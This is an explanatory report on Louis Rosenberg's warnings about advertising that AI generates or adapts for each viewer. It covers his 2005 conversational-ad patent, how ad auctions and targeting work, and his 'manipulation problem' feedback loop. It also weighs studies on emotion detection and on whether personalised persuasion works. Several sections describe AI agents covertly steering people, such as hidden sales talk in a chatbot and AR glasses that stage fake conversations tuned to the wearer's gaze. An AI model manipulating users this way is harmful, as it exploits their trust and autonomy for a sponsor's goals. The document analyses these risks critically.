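# Louis Rosenberg's warnings about advertising that AI generates for each viewer

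## Who Louis Rosenberg is and how online ads were targeted before generative AI

In targeted generative advertising, an artificial intelligence (AI) system creates or alters an ad's images, video and wording in real time for one viewer. Louis Rosenberg, an American computer scientist and inventor, used the term in May 2023. He argued that such ads would be more persuasive than earlier ads, that the large online platforms would compete to make them, and that lawmakers should set limits first. He expected the ads to draw on stored facts about each viewer and, later, on the viewer's emotions.

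Online advertising was already personal in a weaker sense before generative AI. In ordinary targeted advertising, a company uses data about a person, or about a group the person resembles, to choose which existing ad to show them. How much of Rosenberg's warning concerns something new depends a good deal on what that older system could do.

### Career

Rosenberg, born in 1969, studied mechanical engineering at Stanford University and received his doctorate there in 1994. His early research was in augmented reality, which adds computer-generated sights, sounds or sensations to a person's experience of real surroundings. In 1992, at what is now the Air Force Research Laboratory, he built a system called Virtual Fixtures. The user wore an upper-body exoskeleton to steer two real robots and perceived artificial guides laid over the workspace. His thesis was about how such overlays improve an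 operator's performance at remote tasks. *Louis Rosenberg, PhD*, a biography from his company, Unanimous AI, describes Virtual Fixtures as the first functional augmented reality system of its kind and credits him with over 300 patents.

He has mostly worked at companies he founded. According to AWE's *Louis Rosenberg*, a 2026 biography for an augmented reality conference, he started Immersion Corporation in 1993 and took it public in 1999, then founded Outland Research in 2004 and Unanimous AI in 2014. Immersion develops touch feedback, which makes a mouse or game controller push back against the hand. Outland worked on augmented reality, and Google acquired it in 2011, according to Crowdsourcing Week's *Dr. Louis Rosenberg*. Unanimous AI, which he still runs, makes software that pools the judgement of groups.

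### The 2005 patent application

Rosenberg's connection to advertising is through the company Outland. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), a short workshop paper, he defines "conversational AI" as automated agents that hold a dialogue with individual people. One of the two references he gives for the definition is his own patent application, "Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising", which he first filed as a provisional application on 10 June 2005. A provisional application secures an early date and gives the inventor a year to file a full one. Rosenberg filed the full version on 31 March 2006, and the US patent office published it that December.

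Television viewers can leave the room during a commercial or fast-forward past it, so the sponsor pays without knowing whether anyone watched. To address this, Rosenberg (2006) proposed paying people to talk with the ad in *Methods and Apparatus for Conversational Advertising*. An automated agent on a computer, either a synthetic voice alone or a voice with an animated character, promotes a product and asks the user questions. Speech recognition software picks out the words of each reply, and other software finds a fitting response in a store of prepared dialogue, pictures and video clips.

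Tags match the stored pieces to kinds of people. The characteristics Rosenberg lists for the tags include age, income, political affiliation, known medical conditions and personality type. In his car example, a user in Florida hears about the air conditioning, and a user in Canada hears about handling in snow. An elderly man from rural Texas gets an agent with a slow Texas accent. Someone whose profile records that they like red sees the car in red, or talks to a character in a red shirt.

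The system also times the conversation, counts the user's words and questions, and, if it has a camera, can check whether the user smiles at the agent's joke. It uses these measurements to calculate a payment in "reward units", which the user can spend on films, music or other media. It records which faces, accents and conversational strategies kept this user in conversation longest, so that it can use them more often in future. A central server can average the results by age, sex or income, showing the sponsor which conversations keep which groups engaged.

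Rosenberg had therefore designed a commercial system for adaptive, personalised sales talk nearly eighteen years before his 2023 articles. This is good evidence that he had long known the subject, as someone who proposed to build such a system, but not that he saw a danger in it in 2005. He presented tailoring as a benefit to both sponsor and user, and users in his design earn a reward for taking part and can leave at any time. The design also measured participation, which does not show whether anyone bought a car.

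The tailoring he described also had a practical limit, because the agent drew on a store of promotional material and someone had to prepare and tag a version for each kind of user.

### How ordinary targeted advertising works

Ads on websites and social networks had much the same limit. Companies became very good at deciding who should see an ad, but people still made the ad beforehand.

To target ads, a platform such as Facebook or Google records what people search for, watch, follow and click on its own pages. It learns about their browsing elsewhere through cookies, which are small files that a website leaves in the browser to recognise it later, and through code that shops put on their pages to report visits and purchases. Advertisers add their own customer lists. In The Fulcrum article *Generative AI and its rapid incorporation into advertising*, a professor of privacy and technology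 policy argues that the advertising business gives companies every financial incentive to capture and keep as much of this data as they can.

Much of the resulting profile (the stored data about a person) is guesswork. Few people tell an ad platform that they have children, but many buy toys. A statistical model trained on the purchases of known parents can estimate how likely another toy buyer is to be a parent. The estimates are wrong often enough for people to notice. The professor in The Fulcrum received ads suited to a parent who buys lots of toys, and others for going back to school, which held no interest. In AdExchanger's *Why Personalized Ads Go Wrong and How to Do Them Right*, Magnus Revang, a product chief at a conversational AI company, recalls that Amazon recommended adult diapers to him when he turned 45. Another man in the article bought a guide to Portugal for a holiday, and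 the seller was still sending him ads for Portuguese travel guides two years later. Revang thinks most companies are too small, and hold too little data, to personalise properly.

Advertisers then use the profiles to define an audience. They may ask for women aged 25 to 40 in Ohio who seem interested in running. They may show ads to people who looked at a particular pair of shoes last week and left without buying, which marketers call retargeting. They may also give the platform a list of existing customers and have it find other people with similar profiles. In each case the advertiser is buying access to a group, and each person is shown the ad because they belong to it.

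An auction settles which advertiser gets a given slot. When someone opens a page, the site or app sends out a request for an ad, with some information about the page, the device and the person. Software acting for the advertisers answers with bids, and the whole exchange takes a fraction of a second. On the large platforms the highest bid does not automatically win, because an advertiser who pays only for clicks is worth nothing to the platform if nobody clicks. The platform multiplies the bid by its own prediction of the response:

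expected value of showing the ad = bid per click × predicted chance of a click

Suppose a shoe company bids $2 per click and the platform predicts that 0.5% of viewers like this one will click. The platform can expect to earn one cent from showing the shoe ad. A toy company bids only $1, but its ad has a predicted click rate of 1.5%, so it is worth one and a half cents and wins. Real formulas add other terms, such as a score for the quality of the ad, but the incentive is still to raise the click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it. A higher rate gets the advertiser more slots for less money and also benefits the platform. Rosenberg expects a race between platforms because of this incentive, which is much older than generative AI.

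A/B testing is the usual way to find out which ad draws more clicks. The advertiser makes two versions, shows each to a random half of the audience, and keeps the one that does better. If 1,000 out of 100,000 people click on version A and 1,200 out of another 100,000 click on version B, the gap is very unlikely to be luck. With 1,000 people in each half, the same rates give 10 clicks and 12, a difference that chance alone would often produce. The method therefore needs a large audience, and it shows only which version works better on average. It reveals little about any one viewer, who may well have preferred the losing ad.

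Dynamic creative optimisation extends this testing to many more versions of an ad. The advertiser supplies parts instead of two finished ads, such as six photographs, five headlines, four offers and three background colours. Software can assemble these into 360 different ads (6 × 5 × 4 × 3), and for each showing it picks a combination based on the viewer's profile and what similar viewers have clicked on. A retargeting ad that shows someone the shoes they looked at yesterday works this way, with the picture and price taken from the shop's catalogue. Chief Marketer's *When AI-Generated Customization Goes From Personalized to Creepy* quotes the journalist Hana Yoo on how long brands have used machine learning to produce thousands of such variations.

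A viewer may well be the only person who ever sees a particular combination of parts. This report still counts the result as ordinary targeted advertising, because every part existed before the viewer arrived. It classifies Rosenberg's talking car ad of 2006 the same way, despite the ad's accents and red shirts.

### What generative AI adds

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on very large numbers of examples. A large language model produces text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject, whereas Rosenberg's 2006 agent was limited to what its stored material covered. Advertisers no longer have to prepare the parts of an ad in advance, because the software can write the headline or make the picture when it is needed.

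BI Norwegian Business School's *Generative advertising* (2025) describes a new division of labour in marketing, in which people set the guidelines and AI produces text, visuals and music for individual users. Its example is a Nike campaign in which personalised videos replace a single global ad.

An ad can be made with AI without being targeted generative advertising. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads* describes Ticketmaster ads that featured several invented families, each loyal to a different football team. Which family a person saw presumably depended on where that person lived and what the platform knew of their behaviour. According to the article, the targeting tools let an advertiser create many versions of an ad and show each to the people it is likely to work on. The system is still choosing among existing ads, whereas Rosenberg is concerned with the further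 step, in which it makes the picture for the person about to see it.

### Rosenberg's writings on the subject

Rosenberg was publicly warning about machine persuasion before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The earliest essay on the subject in *Writings*, his own dated list, is *AI isn't Just About Intelligence, but Manipulating Humanity*, which Futurism published in April 2016. In 2022 he wrote a lot about marketing in the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset. He later cited one of those pieces, the January 2022 TechCrunch essay *The Metaverse Will Be Filled with 'Elves'*, as a source for the virtual spokesperson, an AI character with a human face or voice that speaks for a sponsor.

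The main pieces since then are these:

- 16 February 2023: *The Creepiness of Conversational AI has been put on full display*, in Big Think. Related articles by Rosenberg appeared in VentureBeat on 4 February and in Barron's on 23 February.
- 8 April 2023: *The hidden dangers of generative advertising*, in VentureBeat. He wrote it days after Meta's chief technology officer spoke of plans to make ads with generative AI.
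- 28 April 2023: *The Manipulation Problem*, the workshop paper that cites the 2005 application.
- 6 May 2023: *Why generative AI is more dangerous than you think*, again in VentureBeat, where he sets out targeted generative advertising and its conversational counterpart side by side.
- 17 May 2024: *Agents of manipulation*, in VentureBeat, on AI assistants that hold large stores of personal data about their users.
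- 2025: *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, a book chapter that extends the argument to AI eyewear able to track a wearer's location, behaviour and emotions. A free copy followed online in January 2026.
- By 9 March 2026: *What if the real risk of AI isn't deepfakes — but daily whispers?* The piece is on his author page, VentureBeat's *Louis Rosenberg, Unanimous A.I*, and TechVerda's *AI's Next Frontier* (2026) summarised it on that March date. In it he describes AI as passing from a tool that people use to a "prosthetic" that they wear.

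Most of this is opinion writing. The VentureBeat articles are guest posts, and the workshop paper is five pages long and reports no experiment of his own. Rosenberg reasons like an engineer, from what a system's parts can do to what somebody will probably build with them, and he takes his evidence about persuasion from other researchers. He writes most often about conversation. His case about ads that a person simply looks at appears mainly in the two VentureBeat articles of April and May 2023.

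## Rosenberg's argument that an ad made for one viewer is a new kind of advertising

Rosenberg wrote his April 2023 article for VentureBeat in response to a fairly modest plan by Meta to use generative AI to customise ads for particular audiences. Once software can make a version of an ad for women in Ohio who like running, a version for one particular runner costs little more, and Rosenberg expected companies to keep narrowing their audiences until each viewer was an "audience of one".

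A month later, in a May 2023 VentureBeat article, he named the idea and made it part of a larger argument. He wrote that the usual worries about generative AI are lost jobs, fake content and machines with a will of their own. He thought the first two were manageable and the third was less urgent. In his view, most safety experts and policymakers saw generative AI as a faster way to make familiar things, such as articles and videos, and overlooked that it allows a medium whose content changes for each person. He calls this interactive generative media: promotional material that a system creates or modifies in real time, using personal data about the recipient, to achieve somebody's goal. One form, targeted generative advertising, looks like an ordinary ad. The other, targeted conversational influence, delivers its message in a dialogue.

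### How a targeted generative ad would work

The process starts with two inputs. A sponsor supplies an influence objective, which is what it wants the viewer to do or believe. The platform supplies the viewer's profile, which Rosenberg says may include age, gender, education, values, taste, buying habits, political affiliation and cultural biases.

The AI then makes the ad, choosing the layout, pictures and message for this viewer, down to the fonts and punctuation. It also decides the age, race and clothing of any people shown. Rosenberg asks whether the viewer will see a city or the countryside, autumn or spring, a sports car or a family van. In April he had also suggested that a platform might know which kinds of face a viewer trusts, and that it could blend some of the viewer's own features into the face on the screen.

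After showing the ad, the platform records how the viewer responds and uses the result to make the next one. Rosenberg predicts that over time the system would identify "the hair colors and facial expressions that best draw your attention".

An invented example gives an idea of the scale. A carmaker wants people to book test drives, and its ad has ten elements. Six are inside the picture: the setting, the season, the model of car, its colour, the driver's age and the driver's clothes. The other four are the layout, the font, the background colour and the headline. With four options for each element, the number of possible ads is

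4^10 = 1,048,576

Suppose the viewer is a 45-year-old father who hikes and has recently been looking at child seats. A carmaker with fifty finished ads can show him the closest match, perhaps a family van on a city street. The generative system creates an ad for him that shows a green van on a forest road in autumn, with a driver about his age in a walking jacket. He scrolls past it. The next ad keeps the van but changes the headline to one about luggage space. He clicks, and the system then shows him practical headlines more often.

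Rosenberg compares existing influence campaigns to buckshot aimed at broad groups, and the new kind to heat-seeking missiles that home in on one person. He had used the same comparison a few months earlier in Big Think to describe conversation, which it suits better, because a heat-seeking missile corrects its course in flight, while any correction to a picture the viewer has seen has to wait for the next ad. The buckshot comparison also understates how precise ordinary targeting is, since retargeting ads already show individual people products they have looked at, such as shoes.

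### Which parts are new

The figure of a million versions comes from multiplication and does not depend on generative AI. Dynamic creative optimisation produces versions in the same way, by combining prepared parts. *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022), for example, describes a Yahoo ad with 18 combinations. IAB's trade specification *Dynamic Content Ad Standard Version 1.0* (2017) already provided for choosing the parts in real time.

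Nor is it new to fit the combination to an individual. *Cross-Element Combinatorial Selection for Multi-Element Creative in Display Advertising* (2023) states the task as an equation. Simplified, it is:

best ad = the combination A, built from the stock C, with the highest P(click | A, u)

Here u is the user, and P is the probability that this user clicks when shown A. Rosenberg's kind of ad keeps everything except C, the stock of parts that the system searches. A can instead be any picture or sentence the model can produce.

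In the car example, the four elements around the picture are easy to swap, and 16 prepared pieces cover all 256 combinations. The six elements inside the picture are harder, because a photograph shows them all together. A studio would need 4^6 = 4,096 photographs, or a lot of work with computer graphics, while an image generator makes only the one the system specifies. The difference in cost is very large but still one of degree, since a rich enough carmaker could take all the photographs. A 2023 article in Democracy Journal argued similarly that finer targeting had always required more human work, which had limited the volume of advertising until generative AI.

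Two differences seem to be in kind rather than degree. The first is that the content can be new. The example limited each element to four options, but a language model could write the hiker a headline about a particular mountain road that nobody had listed as an option. *Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) still classes such ads as dynamic creative optimisation, so the label alone does little to settle whether they are a new kind of advertising.

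The other is that the viewer may be the first person to see the ad. At a minute each, one person could check the fifty finished ads in under an hour, but would need more than eight years of full-time work to check the million. With an assembled ad, somebody has approved every part, even though nobody looks at every combination. If a generated headline makes a false claim about fuel consumption, no one at the carmaker may ever have read it.

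Companies can choose to keep that check. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a test of personalised AI video ads in which the marketing team kept full control of the message and used generative AI only to produce the ads. AdExchanger asked one advertiser about television ads that a platform creates on the fly, without prior approval, and the advertiser was still considering the question.

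Generative AI can also add to an advertiser's stock of ready-made ads, as in the Ticketmaster campaign, without creating a new ad for each viewer, as Rosenberg describes. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Pinterest's system in *PinDCO*. Image generators produce more candidate pictures for each ad, and a separate model scores the candidates for each user and selects one. The system has to score pictures for all the competing ads before it knows which ad has won the slot, and the engineers work hard to keep the scoring fast and limit the computation it requires. Generating a new picture for each viewer would require more computation.

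So the novelty Rosenberg points to is real, but it is narrower than "personalised in real time" suggests. Advertisers had that much already.

### From pictures to conversation

Targeted conversational influence starts from the same objective and profile, but delivers the sponsor's message through a dialogue. In Rosenberg's example, someone asks an AI agent on a website for the weather forecast, and the agent works promotional remarks into its answers. He compares this to human selling, where a good salesperson would rather talk to a customer than hand over a brochure, because talking brings out the customer's reservations and lets the salesperson answer them.

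An AI agent could speak in any style, folksy with one person and suave with another. It could start a friendly chat by mentioning musicians or sports teams the person likes. The platform would record whether each customer responds to logic or emotion, and to a limited-time discount or a free extra.

Ads in chatbots don't have to take this form. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* (2026) places the possible formats on a range from obvious to hidden, with OpenAI's proposal of separate ad blocks in the chat window at the obvious end. The ads Rosenberg describes are at the hidden end.

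Rosenberg's later work considers conversational AI that reaches people through glasses and earbuds. In an essay on human resilience, Rosenberg (2026) distinguishes a tool, which amplifies what its user puts in, from a "prosthetic", which also feeds influence back to the user. A cyclist controls a bicycle, but someone with an AI assistant speaking in their ear may not know whether they, the assistant or the company that supplied it is in control.

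*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, his book chapter on AI eyewear, lists seven asymmetries between the person and the AI agent:

- familiarity: the agent has the person's profile, while the person knows nothing about the agent and may trust a face or voice that the system chose for effect
- emotional: the agent can assess the person's feelings, but its own expressions correspond to no feeling
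- continuity: the platform remembers which tactics worked before, while the person may seem to meet somebody different each time
- information: the agent can bring up more facts than anyone could check during a conversation, and can pick the convenient ones
- strategic: developers can train the agent in sales, negotiation, psychology and game theory
- intelligence: the agent may reason and plan better than the person
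- authority: people who regard the assistant as cleverer than themselves may stop questioning it

Only familiarity and continuity apply fully to a picture on a web page, because both come from stored data. Most of the other asymmetries need some kind of exchange. Rosenberg says several asymmetries have no human equivalent. That seems too strong, because a car dealer also knows more about cars than most customers do and can hide what he feels. But the dealer doesn't have a file on the customer's politics or a record of every earlier sales talk. To support the strategic asymmetry, Rosenberg cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego in 2022. DeepNash shows that an AI can learn to deceive in a game with fixed rules, which is quite different from selling a car.

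### The feedback loop

Rosenberg's name for the central danger is the AI manipulation problem. It arises when an AI system takes these steps with one person:

1. It exerts influence on the person.
2. It detects the person's reaction.
3. It adjusts its tactics in response.
4. It repeats the first three steps to achieve the influence objective.

People usually just call this a conversation, as Rosenberg remarks in the 2023 workshop paper. He describes it in the language of control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal, and his example is a thermostat. The owner of a house sets 20 degrees. The thermometer reads 18, the thermostat finds the house two degrees short and turns on the heater, and when the house gets too warm it turns the heater off again. For advertising, the parts correspond like this:

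| Part | House | AI agent in a dialogue | Generated image ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Temperature the owner sets | Sponsor's influence objective | Sponsor's influence objective |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The person's words, perhaps also a camera, microphone or eye tracker | Record of clicks, viewing time and purchases |
| Controller | Thermostat running a heater | Generative AI choosing what to say | Generative AI choosing what to show |
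| System under control | House | Person | Person |
| Next adjustment | Within minutes | At the next remark | At the next ad, perhaps days later |

In the chapter's fuller example, a man who wants a new car sits in a coffeehouse wearing AI glasses. While he looks away, the glasses add a couple to the next table, realistic enough to pass for customers. They chat while the system tracks his gaze and pupils to detect when he starts listening. Then they turn to a car they say they just bought, and his reactions steer the conversation without his knowing it. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance, and if his attention drops when they mention the sound system, they change the subject.

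A generated image ad fits this pattern only loosely, because the system adjusts the ad between viewings. The system also has very little data on each viewer. If the hiker sees fifty of the carmaker's ads and clicks on 1% of what he sees, the expected number of clicks is 0.5, and the system has forty options to learn about. It would have to draw on other people's behaviour. Pinterest does this, and Hao and colleagues explain that results from a small group of users are more specific but sparser and noisier, so the company combines small groups with large ones. They also note that newer image generators learn from audience responses, which creates a feedback loop with an audience rather than with one viewer.

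Making each ad unique also makes it harder to estimate how often people will click on it. Feizi and colleagues point out that a platform can learn the click rate of an ordinary search ad because many users see the same ad. They ask how it could learn a click rate at all when a language model words the ad differently every time. The platform might learn that green vans or practical headlines do well, but it would have no past clicks for a picture that one person sees once. Rosenberg could answer that platforms also measure other behavior, such as how long someone pauses over an ad, which gives them much more data.

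The thermostat comparison has a weakness that also applies to conversation. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but clicks and smiles are only signs of what the sponsor wants, so an agent that gets better at producing smiles may not sell more cars.

### The dispute over reading emotion

Rosenberg's loop would be much more powerful if its sensors could detect feelings. Writing in Big Think in 2023, he argued that AI systems already could, using "micro-expressions" in the face and voice that no human would notice, faint changes in complexion from blood flow, and tiny changes in the pupils. He used this to answer the objection that human salespeople already read their customers, arguing that a virtual spokesperson would do so far better.

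Four years earlier, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) had disputed part of this in a large review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They examined the evidence that people show anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in characteristic facial movements. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. People also scowl when concentrating or confused. They concluded that commercial "emotion recognition" software detects facial movements, not emotions, and that inferring feelings from the face alone is "at best incomplete" however good the algorithm.

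Later figures support the same conclusion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The average correlation between an emotion and its expected expression was 0.31, so one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. People experiencing an emotion showed the expected expression 22% of the time.

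For blood flow, Rosenberg's workshop paper cites a 2018 study of facial colour. Aleix Martinez co-wrote both that study and the 2019 review. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* (2022) suggests that facial colour may reveal only whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. In *Red color facilitates the detection of facial anger* (2019), the researchers found that redness made faces look angrier, but by less than five points on a percentage scale of intensity, and they doubted that colour alone could convey emotion efficiently. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a 2026 review, confirms that changing a face's colour changes how people judge it. These studies do not show how well a camera could infer a real person's feelings from their complexion.

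Tests of recent AI models are mixed. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026), an audio model classified the emotion in 704 lines of dialogue. It matched annotators' labels on 54.8% of lines when it had only the words and 52.3% when it also had the sound, so the voice did not help. Adding the preceding lines raised the figures to 57.5% and 56.5%. The labels record how the dialogue came across to the annotators, which may differ from what a speaker felt.

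*Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models on material with degraded or missing faces or sound. Every model scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that accounts for both missed emotions and wrong labels. When facial detail was poor, removing the audio cut one Gemini model's score from about 50 to 37. Some of the models were small, and stronger systems may do better.

Some evidence also supports Rosenberg. *An Artificial Intelligence Model for Sensing Affective Valence and Arousal* (2025) cites research that filmed people watching emotional films and found that their facial movements varied with how pleasant and how intense the experience was. That might be all an advertiser needs. The system in the coffeehouse only has to predict when the man will listen, and it may be able to do that from his gaze without labeling his emotion as "anger". *Overconfident, but angry at least* (2025) reports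 that companies already use automatic coding of facial expressions mainly for marketing, despite its limits.

Barrett and colleagues thought software might identify emotions if it combined many measurements of one person, such as face, posture, voice, gaze and bodily signals, across many situations. The glasses in Rosenberg's chapter would collect similar data. Their review is therefore strong evidence against his 2023 claim that a webcam can reveal inner feelings, but much weaker evidence against his later scenario, which nobody has yet shown to work.

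### Products and propaganda

Rosenberg's main fear is that a system built to sell products could be given a different influence objective. An agent that can talk someone into buying a car could also try to convince them that a safe medicine is part of a plot, choosing its evidence from the whole internet. He wrote in VentureBeat in May 2023 that the big threat is "not the optimized ability to sell you a pair of pants", and the later chapter likewise says that selling customers more than they meant to buy is no threat to society.

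The technical step is small, since only the goal changes, but the message still has to reach people. A 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which was not a reply to Rosenberg, argues that generative AI makes disinformation much cheaper to produce but doesn't reduce the far higher cost of getting it into people's feeds. That limit also applies to image ads, because a propagandist has to pay for each showing like any other sponsor. It would be weaker for an assistant that people wear and consult all day, because whoever controls the assistant already has their attention.

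## Whether such ads work better and whether companies make them

In May 2023, just after Meta and Google had both announced plans to use generative AI in making online ads, Rosenberg wrote in VentureBeat that these methods would become standard practice if they brought sponsors more clicks. An "arms race" would then follow, he predicted, with all the major platforms competing to customise their ads.

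AI can make a better ad for everybody, and it can also fit an ad to one person. Rosenberg's forecast combines the two, but a platform earns the same from a click either way, so the race he predicts could begin without any viewer getting an ad made just for them.

### Why more clicks would start a race

The ad auction already rewards a higher click-through rate. If an advertiser bids $1 per click and 3.73% of viewers click its ad, each showing is worth 3.73 cents to the platform. If a new picture raises the rate to 4.44%, each showing is worth 4.44 cents, and the advertiser could lower its bid to 84 cents and keep its place (0.84 × 4.44 = 3.73).

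Competitors with old pictures then lose slots or pay more to keep them, so they have a reason to get new pictures too. If everyone's rate rises by the same proportion, the auction order returns to what it was, but an advertiser who alone went back to the old pictures would fall behind. Platforms face similar pressure, because advertisers can move their budgets to whichever platform sells them the cheapest clicks.

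### Ads that AI makes for everybody

The two click rates in that example come from a real test. Anindya Ghose of New York University and three colleagues compared ads by human experts, expert ads that AI modified, and ads that AI made from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the ads made from scratch drew up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads. The modified ads did no better than the originals, apparently because the existing design constrained the AI too much.

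According to The Decoder, the 19% comes from a field study on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps. Dataïads, a vendor of advertising software, gives the click rates as 3.73% and 4.44%. The gain is 0.71 percentage points, or about seven more clicks per thousand showings. The researchers compared ways of making an ad, so tailoring ads to individual viewers doesn't explain the gain.

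Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura got a similar result on Instagram with an outdoor-activities company. Marketers generated background pictures, checked them against the brand's standards and tested them in a live campaign, while software used the results to search for better ones. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports that these pictures beat both the human designs and pictures from an AI model tuned only for attractiveness. The process used feedback from an audience to improve the pictures, and people still approved them.

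In a third comparison, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed 800 people a human-made and an AI-made ad for the same invented phone, and 59.1% preferred the AI ad. The advantage was largest for ads that cited experts (63.0%) and almost disappeared for ads that warned of limited supply (51.5%). A computer scientist with no training in advertising had picked the AI ads from the models' output.

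AI-generated ads can bring sponsors more clicks, so Rosenberg's condition holds in its simplest form. Whether tailoring an ad to one viewer increases clicks further is harder to answer.

### Personal videos on WhatsApp

The field experiment closest to what he described took place in India. Kapoor and Kumar (2025), in *Frontiers*, sent WhatsApp ads to 21,328 customers of a retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly assigned the customers to get personalised AI videos, personalised images with text, or a single generic video.

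The videos used an avatar of the brand's ambassador. Software made it from 10 to 15 minutes of recorded material, and it could deliver any script. In one script, the avatar greets a customer called Esha by name, says it hopes she is enjoying chemical-free living, and asks whether she has seen the new cleaner sheets.

MIT IDE's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* reports that the click-through rate for these videos was 9.4 percentage points higher than for the personalised images and 6.5 points higher than for the generic video. Kapoor and Kumar also use percentage points in their own abstract. Zaino, in *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, gives the figures as "9.4% higher" and "6.5% higher", which would be far smaller gains. If 10% of the generic group had clicked, a gain of 6.5 points would mean a rate of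 16.5% for these videos, while a gain of 6.5 per cent would mean 10.65%.

The 6.5 points are the better measure of personal fit, because both groups watched a video. By subtraction, the generic video did about three points better than the personalised image, so the format mattered too.

This is the best evidence for Rosenberg in a real market, though the system was much simpler than the one he warns about. The marketing team based its scripts on purchase history and did not try to infer anyone's personality or mood. Each customer also saw only one such ad, and people may click on a video that says their name because they have never seen one before. Kapoor and Kumar warn that the effect may fade as such videos become common.

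They estimate that creating a celebrity's avatar costs about $120,000 and that each personal video made with it then costs about $1. If a $1 video brings 0.065 extra clicks, each extra click costs about $15. A retailer might pay that to win back a good customer, but an advertiser who bids $1 per click on a social network would not. These estimates are rough, and cheaper video generation would lower the cost per click. Headlines are also much cheaper to generate than videos.

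### What personal fit adds

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI-written text in Meta's ad system by advertising a travel article to four audiences in the United Kingdom. For each audience they ran a general ad and three tailored ones. One adapted the tone, another added themes that might appeal to the group, and the third stressed the parts of the article that seemed to suit the group. The figures below are the shares of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with the ad.

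| Audience | General ad | Tone | Added themes | Stress on parts of the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 and over | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

No kind of tailoring raised engagement significantly across the groups, and adapting the tone significantly lowered it among older adults. However, each version reached only roughly 500 to 800 people, so a gain as large as the one in the Google test (19% of 21%, or four points) could easily have gone undetected. Meta's software also chose who saw each ad, so the groups were not strictly comparable.

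Tailoring had a clearer advantage on cost. In every audience, the cheapest tailored ad cost less per interaction than the general ad. Among young people, for example, it cost 10 euro cents against 13. The cheapest of three tailored ads will often beat a single general ad by luck, but an advertiser trying to save money would still choose it. That would be enough to keep companies competing to tailor ads even if tailoring persuaded nobody.

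The researchers then ran ads with tailored text without telling Meta whom to target. With no text, 62.7% of the people who saw the ad were men. Text in a tone meant for women lowered that to 54.4%. Tailored wording can therefore change who sees an ad, and some of what looks like persuasion may come from the platform showing the ad to different people. But the change can be the opposite of what was intended. Adapting the tone for people over 55 cut their share of the audience from about 14% to 8%.

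In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) let participants divide a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading an appeal for each. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalized appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Appeals written by AI raised slightly more than those written by people in both experiments.

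The same experiments show that readers rate an appeal as less persuasive when it is tailored to a wrong guess about them, which matters because so much of an advertising profile is guesswork. In the second experiment, readers rated generic AI appeals at 4.94 out of 7 for persuasiveness, correctly tailored ones at 4.93 and wrongly tailored ones at 4.55. Even correct tailoring did not improve on the generic appeals. The wrong appeals were a harsh test because they suited a person who was the reader's opposite in almost every respect, whereas real profiles are usually wrong about only some things.

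The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models tried to change each participant's mind on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Some models had personal information, such as the participant's age, gender, party, and starting opinion and the reasons for it.

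Using that information added 0.43 points to the change in opinion on average, and no method added more than one point. By comparison, models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to offer facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. Hackenburg had also studied the question with Helen Margetts in an earlier paper, from 2024, which Caffier and colleagues count among those that found no benefit from personalisation.

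With so many participants, the 0.43-point difference is unlikely to be far off by chance in either direction. It measures the effect of giving the model a file on the person. A model without the file could still read each reply and respond to it, so both groups had some of the adjustment that Rosenberg describes. The result is strong evidence against his emphasis on stored profiles, at least for political opinions, but very little evidence against the feedback loop.

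For over a year the main result on the other side was a debating experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) matched 900 people with a human or GPT-4 for ten-minute debates. The researchers gave some opponents the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a human without them.

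That comparison changes both who is debating and whether they have the facts. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with them to GPT-4 without them, and the original paper reported a significant difference (P = 0.04). In September 2026 the researchers withdrew that claim. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, gives a 48.7% rise in the odds, with P = 0.07 and a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts may have helped a lot or not at all. The debate experiment is therefore no longer good evidence against Hackenburg's result, but it doesn't support that result either.

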